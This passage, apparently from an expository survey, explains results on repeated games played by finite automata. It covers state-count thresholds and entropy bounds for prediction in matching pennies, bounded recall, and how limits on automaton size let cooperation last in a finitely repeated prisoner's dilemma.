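A deterministic machine that beats every 10-state opponent therefore has at least 990 states. A player 1 with ten states can also repeat shorter strings. Those with periods 1 to 9 require another 976 states, which raises the lower bound to 1,966.

Player 2 cannot get far below this limit by randomizing. An automaton with m states can fully predict at most m of those 1,966 sequences. If player 1 picks one of the sequences at random, player 2 needs at least 1,947 states to fully predict it with probability 99%.

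### Sizes for a ten-state opponent

The constructions differ by many orders of magnitude even for a very small player 1. For matching pennies with k = 10, the sizes are:

| Player 2's automaton | States | What player 2 can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porath's full list | about 10^25 | One fixed machine beats every opponent |
| Neyman's random attempts | about 5 × 10^5 | Against any given opponent, the draw fails with a chance below 1% |
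| Random attempts, enough for all opponents at once | 6 × 10^6 | One fixed machine beats every opponent |
| Lower bound from strings of period 10 | 990 | No smaller fixed machine beats every opponent |
| Lower bound from strings of periods 1 to 10 | 1,966 | No smaller fixed machine beats every opponent |

"Beating" an opponent here means winning every round after some point. The figure for random attempts comes from solving (1 − 1/10,240)^ℓ = 0.01, which gives about 47,155 attempts and 471,550 states. Even if player 2 lost every round whenever the draw failed, its average gain would be at least 0.98.

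This guarantee assumes that player 1 chooses its automaton without knowing player 2's draw. If player 1 knew the draw, it could look for an automaton that the resulting machine fails to beat. Player 2 could safely reveal the complete design of a machine that beats every opponent. Such a machine needs about twelve times as many states, if player 2 uses random attempts in both cases.

As with the fixed list of coin tosses, it is hard to check that a given 6-million-state machine is good. A brute-force check would require playing it against about 10^17 strategies. The full list is far larger, but it beats every opponent by design.

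The gap between 1,966 and 6 million is the polynomial factor, which is still large at k = 10. On an exponential scale it becomes negligible as k grows, because the logarithm of a polynomial in k, divided by k, goes to zero.

### The threshold for prediction

On that scale, Neyman and Spencer find exactly how large player 2 must be. For player 2 to hold player 1 nearly to the pure maxmin in every zero-sum game with action sets I and J, it is necessary and sufficient that

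lim inf (log m)/k ≥ min(log |I|, log |J|) as k → ∞,

where |I| and |J| are the numbers of actions. The lower limit, lim inf, is used because (log m)/k need not converge. The condition says that the ratio may dip below the threshold as k grows, but only by amounts that shrink to zero. In matching pennies, both players have two actions and the threshold is 1, so m must be roughly 2^k or more.

Neyman, in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, calls this effective prediction and defines it without reference to payoffs. For any rule that assigns one of player 2's actions to each of player 1's actions, player 2 must be able to follow the rule in almost every round, as if it had seen player 1's move first. If the rule assigns a best reply to each action, player 2 holds player 1 to the pure maxmin.

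The smaller number of actions matters because player 2 can guess either player 1's actions or its own best replies to them. If player 1 has a hundred actions and player 2 has two, player 2 only needs to guess which of its own two actions will be right, so there are 2^k possible lists of k replies instead of 100^k lists of player 1's actions. Neyman and Spencer's automaton therefore counts a guess as right if player 1's payoff in that round is no higher than the pure maxmin, whichever action player 1 took.

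A particular game may require far fewer states than the general threshold. One example is matching pennies with a third action for each player, where player 1's new action loses against heads and tails, and player 2's new action loses against everything. The general threshold is now 3^k, but player 2 never needs its third action, so about 2^k states are still enough. Neyman and Spencer leave open how to find the exact threshold for a given payoff function.

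### Why a few errors save so many states

Neyman's construction works at 2.001^k, where player 2 ends up winning every round. Just below 2^k, player 2 no longer has enough attempts to find a perfect list of guesses, but it can still predict its opponent using an imperfect list, which is far easier to find.

Suppose an attempt consists of 1,000 guesses. Only one of the 2^1000 possible lists of guesses is correct in every round. If player 2 accepts up to 10 errors, about 2.7 × 10^23 lists succeed, one for each way to choose at most 10 wrong rounds out of 1,000. Each choice gives exactly one list, even if player 1's automaton reacts to errors, because the earlier rounds determine player 1's coin, and player 2's guess must match that coin in a right round and be the other coin in a wrong round. Accepting errors in up to 1% of the rounds therefore makes a successful list about 2^78 times more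 likely, so player 2 needs correspondingly fewer attempts.

For long lists, the number of ways to place errors in a share x of k rounds is about 2^(H(x)k), where

H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

is the entropy of x. The ratio H(x)/x grows without limit as x goes to zero. The first few errors therefore save the most, and player 2 can give up a small fraction of the exponent in exchange for an even smaller share of errors.

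This count alone does not finish the proof, because the errors might bunch together in the part of the list that repeats. A list with 1% errors overall could settle into a short cycle with 50% errors. Neyman and Spencer deal with this in three steps:

1. They count only lists whose errors are few and more than 2K rounds apart, for a large constant K. There are still enough of these lists.
2. They make each attempt slightly longer than k rounds. Even after we set aside every round within K rounds of an error, more than k rounds remain, so player 1's automaton must be in the same state in two of them. Any cycle that starts and ends at such a pair contains few errors.
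3. They let player 2 draw both the start and the end of the cycle at random. Its automaton keeps count of the successful guesses, and moves on to the next attempt if more than a share 1/K of the cycle goes wrong.

Keeping count multiplies the number of states only by a polynomial in k. Therefore, for every ε there is a δ such that, once k is large enough, player 1's average in matching pennies stays below −1 + ε for any m above 2^((1−δ)k), so the average does not jump at m = 2^k.

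To keep errors to at most 2% of the cycle, the inequalities in this proof require a δ of about 10^−178. The proof therefore settles what happens in the limit near 2^k but gives no useful estimate for a base such as 1.999.

The same count shows why prediction cannot be perfect below the threshold. Suppose player 1 tosses k coins and repeats the resulting string. If player 2 starts a pass through the string from a given state, it errs in at most a fraction x of the rounds for at most 2^(H(x)k) of the possible strings, where H is the binary entropy function. Its m states together therefore cover at most m · 2^(H(x)k) strings. If log m is less than (1 − H(x))k by a fixed fraction of k, this is a vanishing share of all 2^k strings as k grows, and player 2 almost always errs in more than a fraction x of the rounds.

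By this calculation, when m = 1.999^k and k is large, player 2 must guess wrong at least about once in 22,000 rounds, so player 1 loses at most about 0.9999 per round. This agrees with Neyman and Spencer's remark that the value at that size is strictly above −1 but quite close to −1. Further below the threshold, player 2's unavoidable errors are no longer negligible.

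## How much prediction a given size advantage buys, and how many rounds it takes

In matching pennies, player 2 gains almost nothing while its size is subexponential in k, and it predicts nearly every move once it has about 2^k states. For sizes in between, its success depends on the size exponent θ, the limit of (log₂ m)/k, where m is its number of states. With 2^(k/2) states, θ is 0.5. Information theory limits how well player 2 can predict at each θ.

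### Entropy and mutual information

If a random variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Peretz, in *The Entropy Method and Repeated Games with Bounded Memory*, describes the entropy of a random variable as the expected number of bits needed to communicate its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The entropies of independent variables add up, so k independent fair coins have k bits.

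The mutual information of two variables is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. It measures how much the uncertainty about X falls, on average, when we learn Y. Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin and player 2 matches it 90% of the time, whichever side it shows. Before we see player 2's coin, player 1's coin has 1 bit of entropy. Afterwards it has 0.47, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A variable with only m possible values can carry at most log m bits about anything else.

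### The limit on the match rate

Suppose player 1 defends itself as before, by drawing k fair coins and repeating them. At the start of each pass, player 2's automaton is in one of m states, which carries at most log m bits about the k coins. During the pass player 2 also sees the coins player 1 has already shown, but these carry no information about the coins still to come. The information each guess carries about its own coin, summed over the k guesses, is therefore at most log m bits. This is an average of at most (log m)/k bits per round, which tends to θ in the limit.

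This is a special case of a lemma that Peretz credits to Neyman and Okada's *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall* (2009). Let X be player 1's sequence of n actions, let τ be the strategy player 2 uses against it, and let a and b be the two players' actions in a round picked at random. Then

I(a; b) ≤ H(a) − H(X)/n + I(X; τ)/n.

The first two terms on the right measure how far player 1's sequence falls short of full randomness, and the third measures what player 2 knows about the sequence in advance. If the sequence consists of independent fair coin flips, the first two terms cancel and only the third remains.

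Now let q be player 2's match rate, the share of rounds in which it guesses right. Anyone who sees player 2's coin can work out player 1's coin by learning one more thing, namely whether the two match. That takes at most H(q) bits, where H is again the binary entropy function. Player 2's coin must therefore already carry at least 1 − H(q) bits about player 1's, and so

1 − H(q) ≤ (log m)/k.

At the limit, H(q) = 1 − θ. Solving this for q gives the highest possible match rate. The last column shows what player 2 would achieve by storing a share θ of the coins exactly and guessing the rest:

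| Size exponent θ | Highest match rate | Highest average gain | Match rate from storing a share θ of the coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56% | 0.12 | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 0.37 | 55% |
| 0.25 | 79% | 0.57 | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 0.78 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 98.7% | 0.97 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The limit is well above the values in the last column because a rough description of the whole sequence helps player 2 more than an exact description of part of it. Lossy data compression is based on the same principle.

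For small θ, the highest gain is about 1.18 times the square root of θ. To double a small gain, player 2 must quadruple θ, which means raising its number of states to the fourth power.

The inequality holds for any finite k and m, and it is slightly stronger than the bound from Azuma's inequality. If player 1 has k = 10,000 states and player 2 has m = 10^20, then (log m)/k is 0.0066 and player 2 gains at most 0.096 per round, compared with 0.104 under the Azuma bound. Player 2 would need about 10^80 states to double the 0.096 bound.

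### When the limit is exact

Player 2 can reach these match rates if it knows that player 1 ignores its moves. Neyman (2006), in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, considers the game in which player 1 may use only oblivious automata with k states, while player 2 may use any automaton with m states. He announces that the value of this game converges for every θ, and that in any zero-sum stage game the limit is

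v(θ) = max over p of min over Q of E_Q[g(i, j)].

Here p is a probability distribution on player 1's actions. Q is a joint distribution of both players' actions in which player 1's actions have distribution p and the mutual information between the two players' actions is at most θ. Player 1 chooses how often to play each action, and player 2 then correlates its own actions with player 1's to hurt player 1 as much as θ bits allow. At θ = 0 player 2 cannot correlate its actions with player 1's, so v(0) is the value of the stage game. Once θ reaches the logarithm of the number of actions available to whichever player has fewer, the limit on mutual information has no effect and v(θ) is the pure maxmin.

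Neyman defers the proof to a then-forthcoming paper, but we can see how player 2 does it in matching pennies. Player 2 works through random lists of guesses, as in Neyman and Spencer's construction, but plays each list in a loop and keeps it as long as the match rate stays at q or above. A random list of k guesses matches a given sequence at rate q or better with probability about 2^(−(1 − H(q))k), so about 2^((1 − H(q))k) lists are enough, apart from factors polynomial in k. Player 2 must also draw the length of each list at random, because player 1's sequence may have a period shorter than k. Doing this and counting the matches each add another polynomial factor, so the exponent is 1 − H(q), the same as in the limit.

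Neyman adds that the same formula holds if player 2's automaton can randomize during play and change its rules from round to round. The formula also applies when player 2 is trying to predict a natural process with an unknown periodic pattern, since such a process doesn't depend on the predictions either.

### Opponents that react

In G(k, m), player 1 may use any automaton with k states, including oblivious ones, so it can still secure v(θ), and the match rates in the table remain upper limits. Neyman and Spencer use this fact to show that in some games, nearly perfect prediction is impossible when θ stays below the threshold.

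However, player 1 might do better than v(θ) by reacting to player 2's moves. The looping strategy relies on player 1 repeating the same coins each time the list restarts. An automaton that reacts may be in a different state by then, so a list that matched 89% of its coins in the first loop may match far fewer in the second. Neyman and Spencer's solution requires errors to be very rare, so it gives no useful guarantee at θ = 0.5, where errors make up 11% of the rounds. The results so far show only that player 2's average gain at θ = 0.5 is between 0 and 0.78.

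It is unclear whether the value of G(k, m) has a limit for every θ. Neyman conjectured in 1997 that it does, and that the limit varies continuously with θ, except possibly for a jump at one critical value. Neyman and Spencer's theorem rules out a jump at the threshold for full prediction, but in 2008 they still listed the rest of the conjecture as open.

### Limiting player 1's randomness

If player 2 instead has no limit, it can remember every round, and player 1's protection is the amount of randomness in its strategy. Neyman and Okada (1999) introduced a measure of this randomness, called strategic entropy, in *Strategic entropy and complexity in repeated games*. When player 1 uses a mixed strategy and player 2 uses a deterministic one, both players' moves over T rounds form a random sequence whose entropy comes entirely from player 1. The strategic entropy of player 1's strategy is the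 highest entropy this sequence can have under any deterministic strategy of player 2.

Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, work out what player 1 can guarantee if its strategic entropy averages at most γ bits per round. They first define U(γ) as the most player 1 can guarantee in a single play of the stage game with a mixed action of entropy at most γ. In matching pennies with γ = 0.5, player 1 does best by showing heads with probability 0.11 or 0.89, so U(0.5) = −0.78.

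In the repeated game, player 1 can do better with the same allowance by concentrating its randomness in some rounds instead of spreading it evenly. It tosses a fair coin in every other round and shows heads in the rest, which uses half a bit per round. Player 1 breaks even on average in the coin-toss rounds and loses the others, for an overall average of −0.5.

The general result replaces U with its concavification, cav U, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below U. In matching pennies, cav U is a straight line:

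(cav U)(γ) = γ − 1 for γ between 0 and 1.

As T grows, the most player 1 can guarantee converges to (cav U)(γ). It never exceeds this limit, and it falls short by at most (value − pure maxmin)/T. In matching pennies, this bound is 1/T.

Player 1 cannot average more than (cav U)(γ) per round. Suppose player 2 knows player 1's mixed strategy and plays the best reply in each round, given the history so far. If player 1's next action then has h bits of entropy, player 1's expected payoff in that round is at most U(h), which is at most (cav U)(h). The average of h across rounds and histories is at most γ, so the average of (cav U)(h) is at most (cav U)(γ) because cav U is concave.

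Player 2's knowledge of the mixed strategy matters here. No minimax theorem applies that would let player 2 do equally well without it, because mixing two strategies can create entropy that neither has. For example, "always heads" and "always tails" have no entropy, but tossing a coin to choose between them creates one bit.

At half a bit per round, the theorem gives player 2 a match rate of 75%, compared with 89% in the earlier table at θ = 0.5. In the table, player 2 has half a bit of memory per round and decides how to spread it, while in the theorem player 1 has half a bit of randomness per round and decides where to use it.

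Peretz introduces the subject with a sequence that is only partly random. It consists of the numbers 0 to 7 in random order, each written as three binary digits, which gives 24 digits to play as heads or tails. There are 40,320 equally likely orders, so the sequence has 15.3 bits of entropy, or 0.64 per round. By the theorem, an unlimited opponent can match at least 68% of the digits. Direct calculation shows that an opponent who keeps track of the remaining numbers and always guesses the digit that more of them share expects to match 17 of the 24, or 71%. The last number, for instance, is completely predictable. If the sequence instead uses all the n-digit binary numbers, the entropy per digit tends to 1 as n grows, and the sequence approaches being as hard to predict as fair coin flips.

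### How long k states last

A player with k states has only a limited amount of randomness, so in a long enough game an unlimited opponent will predict its moves. In matching pennies, player 2 can do this by listing every strategy that player 1's automaton could carry out. In each round, player 2 takes the strategies consistent with play so far and guesses the side of the coin that most of them would show. Every wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining strategies. If there are N strategies at the start, player 2 guesses wrong at most log N times, however long the game lasts.

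For k = 2 there are 26 strategies, so player 2 makes at most 4 wrong guesses. For k = 10 there are fewer than 3 × 10^17, so it makes at most 57. Neyman's automaton with about 470,000 states may make thousands of wrong guesses against the same opponents before it predicts them. Player 2 can do as well as an unlimited player over T rounds if it has more than 2^T states, because it can then remember everything player 1 has done.

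For general k, log N grows like k log k. Neyman conjectured in 1997, and Neyman and Okada proved two years later, that in any zero-sum game an unlimited player 2 can hold player 1 to nearly the pure maxmin once T is much larger than k log k. Any mixed choice among automata with k states has entropy of at most a constant times k log k, and its strategic entropy is no higher. If (k log k)/T goes to zero, player 1's randomness per round does too, and player 1 is left with the pure maxmin. A limit on states, unlike a limit on strategic entropy, allows a minimax theorem, so player 2 can achieve this without knowing how player 1 draws its automaton.

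The other half of the conjecture is that player 1 can secure nearly the value of the stage game when T is much smaller than k log k. This is easy up to T = k, since player 1's ring of k random actions has not yet begun to repeat. After that, an unlimited opponent knows the sequence. With k = 100, where a mixed choice has at most 911 bits of entropy, the figures for matching pennies are:

| Rounds T | Average from repeating 100 random coins | Upper limit on what player 1 can guarantee |
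|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −0.9 | −0.09 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | −0.91 |
| 100,000 | −0.999 | −0.991 |

The two columns are far apart between 200 and 1,000 rounds. The ring of 100 states uses only 100 bits, one for the action in each state. Most of the other 811 bits are in the transitions, which player 1 could also draw at random. O'Connell and Stearns's theorem does not help here. It would give player 1 about 911 unpredictable rounds if player 1 could choose any 2^911 strategies, but those strategies would be fixed sequences of more than 900 coin flips, and an oblivious automaton with 100 states has to repeat itself long before that. Player 1 would instead need automata that react to player 2's moves in a way that player 2 cannot control.

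Neyman also stated a weaker conjecture, for games that last any fixed multiple of k rounds. For even this one to be true, player 1 would have to do much better than a repeated sequence, which already loses half a point per round at T = 2k.

The quantity k log k also appears in work by Gossner and colleagues, who find that two coordinated automata with k states each resemble, in some respects, a single automaton with about k log k states. In Neyman's conjecture, however, the second player is trying to defeat the automaton. Neyman and Spencer listed this half of the conjecture as open in 2008 too. It is unclear whether anyone has since settled it or the conjecture about θ.

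### Players with bounded recall

Bounded recall gives a similar pattern on an exponentially longer scale. In these results recall covers both players' actions, so a player with recall n in matching pennies can distinguish 4^n histories. An automaton with 4^n states can therefore carry out any strategy with recall n.

Lehrer proved in 1988 that player 2 needs exponentially longer recall to gain anything. If player 1 has recall n, and the logarithm of player 2's recall divided by n goes to zero as n grows, player 1 secures nearly the value of the stage game. In the proof Neyman gives, player 1 draws a random sequence of actions much longer than n and repeats it. Player 1 has no counter to track its position in the sequence, but it can work out its position from its own last n actions as long as no run of n actions occurs twice. Such repeats are very unlikely until the sequence is exponentially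 long in n.

For example, if player 1 has a recall of 300 rounds, it can use a sequence of 10^14 fair coin flips. By Neyman's bound, the chance that any run of 300 flips occurs twice is below 1%, and player 1 can discard sequences where this happens. An opponent with a recall a billion times longer, 300 billion rounds, has at most 4^(3 × 10^11) states, which comes to 0.006 bits per flip. By the limit on the match rate, this opponent guesses right at most 55% of the time.

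An opponent that remembers everything eventually wins, but Neyman proved that it gains almost nothing in games of up to exp(Kn) rounds, for some constant K > 0. He conjectured that player 1's payoff falls to the pure maxmin when the game is exponentially long with a larger constant, and noted that this would follow from the result for T much larger than k log k, which Neyman and Okada then proved. For n = 10 in matching pennies, majority guessing makes at most about 1.05 million errors, so player 2 wins roughly 99% of the rounds in a 100-million-round game.

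Neyman and Okada later let recall grow during the game. If player 1 can recall at least K₁ log t rounds at round t, for a suitable constant K₁, it can guarantee the value of the stage game forever, even against an opponent with full recall. If its recall stays below K₀ log t, for some smaller constant K₀, it can guarantee only the pure maxmin.

The proof that too little recall fails works by counting strategies. If player 1 has at most 2^(γt) strategies that differ within the first t rounds, it cannot guarantee an average payoff above (cav U)(γ) over those rounds, whatever the strategies are. In matching pennies, suppose player 1's recall never exceeds 8 rounds during the first million rounds. It then has at most 2^87,381 distinguishable strategies, or 0.087 bits per round, so an unlimited opponent can hold player 1's average payoff to about −0.91.

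Player 1 would be safe with somewhat more than 2 log t rounds of recall. A sequence of t fair coins contains about t²/2 pairs of runs of length r, and the two runs in a pair match with probability 2^(−r). At the millionth round, 47 rounds of recall keep the chance that any two runs match below 1%, so player 1 can still tell where it is in its non-repeating sequence. At the billionth round, it needs 67 rounds of recall to keep the chance that low.

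## How bounded automata sustain cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma

Limiting one player's automaton in a zero-sum game can only benefit the other player, whereas limits in the prisoner's dilemma can benefit both. Players who know how long the game will last have a reason to defect from the first round on, but their automata may have too few states to act on it.

### Why unrestricted players always defect

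In the last round, T, each player earns one more by defecting, whatever the other does, and the other has no later round in which to respond. Both therefore defect. Defecting in round T − 1 then puts no future cooperation at risk, so both defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round back to round 1.

A slightly different argument covers every equilibrium, including those in which the players randomize. Suppose an equilibrium includes some cooperation, and let t be the last round in which either player cooperates with positive probability. From round t + 1 on, both defect and earn 1 per round. A player about to cooperate in round t could instead defect from then on. This would earn 1 more than cooperating in round t and at least 1 in every later round, since a defector never earns less than 1. The player was therefore not using a best reply,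 which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

Neyman notes that the conclusion also holds for correlated and communication equilibria, in which players can coordinate through signals or a mediator. He contrasts it with experiments, in which people do achieve some cooperation.

To carry out the improved strategy, an automaton has to play as before until round t and then switch to defection, so it needs enough states to distinguish round t from earlier rounds.

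### A hundred rounds of tit-for-tat

Let T = 100, with the same payoffs as before. In each round, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0. If both players use tit-for-tat, they cooperate in every round and earn 300 each.

Player 2 could earn 301 by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last. This takes 100 states, because tit-for-tat cooperates in every round and an automaton can count identical inputs only by changing state.

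With 99 states, player 2 can delay its first defection until round 99 at the latest. That is one round too early, because tit-for-tat then defects in round 100:

| Player 2's play against tit-for-tat | States needed | Player 2's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 | 300 |
| Defects only in round 100 | 100 | 301 |
| Defects in rounds 99 and 100 | 99 | 299 |
| Defects in rounds 98 and 100 | 98 | 299 |
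| Always defects | 1 | 103 |

Against tit-for-tat, player 2 earns more than it would by always cooperating only if it defects in round 100 and in no other round. If it defects r times in a row and then cooperates again, it earns r + 3 over r + 1 rounds instead of 3r + 3, a loss of 2r. If it keeps defecting to the end, it earns r + 3 over the last r rounds instead of 3r, which is a gain only when r = 1. If both players have between 2 and 99 states, neither can defect only in round 100, so tit-for-tat against itself is an equilibrium.

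*Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, gives the general range as 2 to T − 1 states. The upper end depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector earned 5 instead of 4, a player with 98 states could defect in rounds 98 and 100 and earn 301 in total, so the equilibrium would already fail at 98 states.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains the result by noting that the intermediate steps of backward induction assume strategies neither player can implement. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) makes the related argument that, if using memory reduces a player's utility, the gain from defecting in the last round may not outweigh the loss from keeping count of the rounds.

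### One limited player is enough

If player 2 has 100 states or more, it will defect against tit-for-tat in the last round. Cooperation can still last until then, as long as player 1 has at most 98 states.

Suppose player 1 uses tit-for-tat. Player 2 cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects, but switches to permanent defection earlier if player 1 defects. Player 2's machine has 100 states. Player 2 earns 301, the most any strategy can earn against tit-for-tat, and so could not do better even with unlimited states.

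Player 1 earns 3 in each of the first 99 rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 297. It would like to defect before player 2 does. If it first defects in round t, it earns

3(t − 1) + 4 + (100 − t) = 2t + 101.

With 98 states, player 1 can wait no later than round t = 98 to defect, which also gives 297, so it gains nothing by defecting. With 99 states, player 1 could wait until round 99 and earn 299, so this equilibrium would fail.

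The players average 2.97 and 3.01, even though one of them has no size limit. Backward induction requires the players to take turns moving their defections earlier, and player 1 cannot do so here.

### Automata that can count to the last round

These examples depend on a strict limit on the number of states. A machine with 99 states has less than 7 bits of memory, and most devices can count to a hundred. If both players have more than T states, each has an incentive to use some of them to count rounds.

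Cooperation is still possible if the players follow a script that keeps their states occupied. The lecture slides outline such a script from *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality* (1994), by the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis:

1. Before play, each player draws a random "business card", a string of d characters that are each C or D. In the first d rounds its automaton plays the card, cooperating for C and defecting for D.
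2. For the next d rounds, the players even out any difference in score that the exchange has produced.
3. The players then repeat a loop. They cooperate for a long stretch and afterwards play the two cards combined by XOR, which means that both cooperate where the cards agree and both defect where the cards differ.
4. If either player departs from the script, the other defects forever.

The cards are the only random element. Each automaton checks every move of the other against the script and uses a single state for punishment.

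In a game of 10,000 rounds with cards of 8 characters, for example, there are 256 possible cards. To even out the scores, each player plays the opposite of its own card in rounds 9 to 16. If only one player defected in a round, only the other defects in the matching round eight rounds later, and if both cooperated, both defect. Each player earns exactly 4 from each pair of matching rounds, whatever the cards, so no card is better than another.

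Let the loop last 1,000 rounds: 991 rounds of cooperation, one round in which both always defect, and 8 rounds for the combined cards. (The fixed defection marks where the read-back begins. Without it, two identical cards would produce a loop of pure cooperation, which takes only one state.) Each automaton then needs the following states:

| Task | States |
|---|---|
| Taking in the other player's card | 255 |
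| Evening out the scores | 2,048 |
| A loop of 1,000 rounds for each of the 256 cards | 256,000 |
| Permanent defection | 1 |
| Total | 258,304 |

This is more than 25 times the number of rounds. An automaton uses only one of its 256 loops in any one game, but it needs all of them because it has no advance information about which card the other player has drawn. If the cards were fixed and known, one loop would be enough, and the other 255,000 states would be free for counting.

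The loops cannot share states, for the same reason as in the earlier count of cyclic strings. Inside a loop the two players always take the same action, so two places with different continuations need different states. An automaton must also store the card, because the players move simultaneously and it therefore cannot copy the other player's moves during the read-back.

### Why counting does not pay

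Suppose player 2 wants to defect in round 10,000 to gain one point. For a given card of player 1, player 2's automaton must distinguish the tenth and last pass through the loop from the nine before it. That takes about 9,000 states for this card instead of 1,000.

Player 2 has to free the extra 8,000 states from other uses, and the states outside the loops total only 2,304. Even if player 2 could do without all of them, it would have to give up the loops for at least six other cards. If player 1 holds one of those cards, player 2 makes a wrong move by the second read-back at the latest. Player 1 then defects for the remaining 8,000 or so rounds, and player 2 loses more than 15,000 points as a result.

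All cards are equally likely, so by counting to the end for one card, player 2 would risk at least a 6 in 256 chance of losing 15,000 points for a 1 in 256 chance of gaining one point. Counting to the end for more cards makes this worse, since each additional card takes another 8,000 states. Defecting early takes no counting, but it triggers the same punishment.

If both players follow the script, each loses 16 points in the opening and an average of 90 over the nine read-backs, compared with full cooperation. Both players average 2.99.

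The script has to closely fit the limit on states, and this one works for limits from 258,304 to about 263,000. At 265,000, an automaton that saves states in the opening can follow all 256 loops and still count to the end for one card, so the players would need more cards or longer loops. Yue and Mengrui, in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, a class presentation that shares the paper's title, call the theorem "fragile" because a larger automaton can earn more.

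When the players' sizes are very different, the script only has to use up the smaller automaton's states. *Pseudorandom Processes* (Urbano and Hernández, 2001) describes such an equilibrium, in which a communication phase is followed by a cycle that depends on the chosen message. The smaller automaton's complexity determines the set of messages. If the larger player has no size limit, it will defect in the last round of any equilibrium, as in the 100-round example.

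### The theorems

Neyman's 1985 theorem concerns a T-round prisoner's dilemma in which the limits on both players' automaton sizes are within a polynomial range of T. For every positive whole number c there is a number T₀ such that, if T ≥ T₀ and both limits lie between T^(1/c) and T^c, the game has an equilibrium in mixed choices of automata whose payoffs are within 1/c of the cooperative payoffs. *Computer Science and Game Theory* states the result with a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation, so each player averages more than 3 − 1/c.

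For c = 10, each player averages more than 2.9. If the game lasts 10^10 rounds and this is at least T₀, the limits may be anywhere from 10 to 10^100 states. The statement gives no value for T₀, so we can't tell from it whether a particular game is long enough.

The later theorem drops the upper limit on the larger player. Let player 1 have k states and player 2 at least as many. Suppose that k grows without bound while (log k)/T goes to zero. Suppose also that the stage game has some feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than its payoff floor, the lowest average to which the other can hold it. Then for every feasible pair that gives each player at least its floor, there are equilibria of the T-round game whose payoffs converge to that pair. (The theorem computes player 2's floor for an opponent that does not randomize, but in the prisoner's dilemma both floors are 1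 in any case.)

An automaton with k states has log k bits of memory, so the condition on k means that the smaller player's memory, in bits, must be small compared with the number of rounds. This condition is natural given the script with business cards, where the players need roughly k different messages to fill k states, ignoring the length of the loops, and each message takes up to log k rounds to send. If log k were a large fraction of T, the exchange alone would take up much of the game.

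Neyman gives an example to show that player 1 must be able to earn more than its floor. Player 1 chooses the row, and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 can always get 1 by playing bottom and can never get more. Both players would accept top and right, but in the last round where player 1 might play top, an unlimited player 2 would switch to left and earn 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 could tolerate a payoff of 0 in the last round because it had earned 3 in every earlier round. Here it has no earlier gains to make up for a 0, so it never plays top. Neyman notes that when player 2 has at least 2^T states, the only equilibrium payoffs are 1 for each player.

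Size limits no longer matter when all the automata are large enough. Neyman states that for every stage game there is a constant c such that, if every player has at least exp(cT) states, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those of unrestricted play. *Computer Science and Game Theory* credits Papadimitriou and Yannakakis with showing that, in the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in every round of every equilibrium if both have at least 2^(T−1) states.

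An automaton with 2^(T−1) states can carry out any strategy in a T-round game. A strategy may need one state in round 1, two in round 2, four in round 3 and so on, which adds up to 2^(T−1) − 1 states over the first T − 1 rounds. In the last round only the action matters, so the automaton can reuse an earlier state that plays the right action. It needs at most one extra state, in case all the earlier states play the same action. The total is therefore at most 2^(T−1), or about 6 × 10^29 states for T = 100.

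These theorems leave a gap for sizes such as 2^(T/10), which are exponential in T but too small for automata to carry out every strategy. In *Codification schemes and finite automata*, Hernández and Urbano (2008) use coding theory to improve on Neyman's bounds on how large automata can be while still allowing cooperation.

### Two versions of the conditions

Neyman published the full results in 1998 in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. The abstract describes a sequence of games G(n) in which the number of rounds and both automata's size limits are at least n. As n grows, the equilibrium payoffs converge to the set of all feasible payoffs at or above the players' floors, provided that one automaton's size limit grows polynomially, or otherwise subexponentially, in n.

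In the prisoner's dilemma, this agrees with the 1997 survey. If the smaller player's size is subexponential in n, it is also subexponential in T, because T is at least n. By the survey's theorem, equilibrium payoffs then come close to every feasible payoff pair in which both players earn at least 1. No equilibrium gives a player less than 1, so the equilibrium payoffs converge to exactly the set of these pairs.

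For other stage games, limiting only one automaton is not enough for convergence. In matching pennies, suppose player 1 has n states, player 2 has no limit and the game lasts n³ rounds. These conditions satisfy the wording of the abstract, but Neyman and Okada's result implies that player 1's payoff goes to −1, below the 0 that player 1 can usually guarantee.

The survey has a separate theorem for convergence in all two-player games, which requires log m to be small compared with both k and T, where m is the size of the larger automaton. If n is the smaller of k and T, the larger automaton's size must therefore be subexponential in n. So the abstract's condition is correct for every two-player game if the "one" automaton is the larger, and for the prisoner's dilemma if that automaton is the smaller.

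According to Neyman, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove the case of his theorem in which the stage payoffs are rational numbers and the target is a single outcome that gives each player more than its floor, such as mutual cooperation. They reach a wider set of payoffs if they also assume that the sizes of both automata are subexponential in the number of rounds.

### Messages and perceptrons

In the business-card script, the players communicate through their moves, so they have to defect in some rounds to send their cards. *Small talk and cooperation* (Zemel, 1989) gives the players a separate channel for messages. Keeping track of the messages takes up memory that a player could otherwise use to count rounds. If sending messages doesn't itself reduce payoffs, such a script doesn't either, because the players can send and check their cards through the channel while they cooperate in every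 round.

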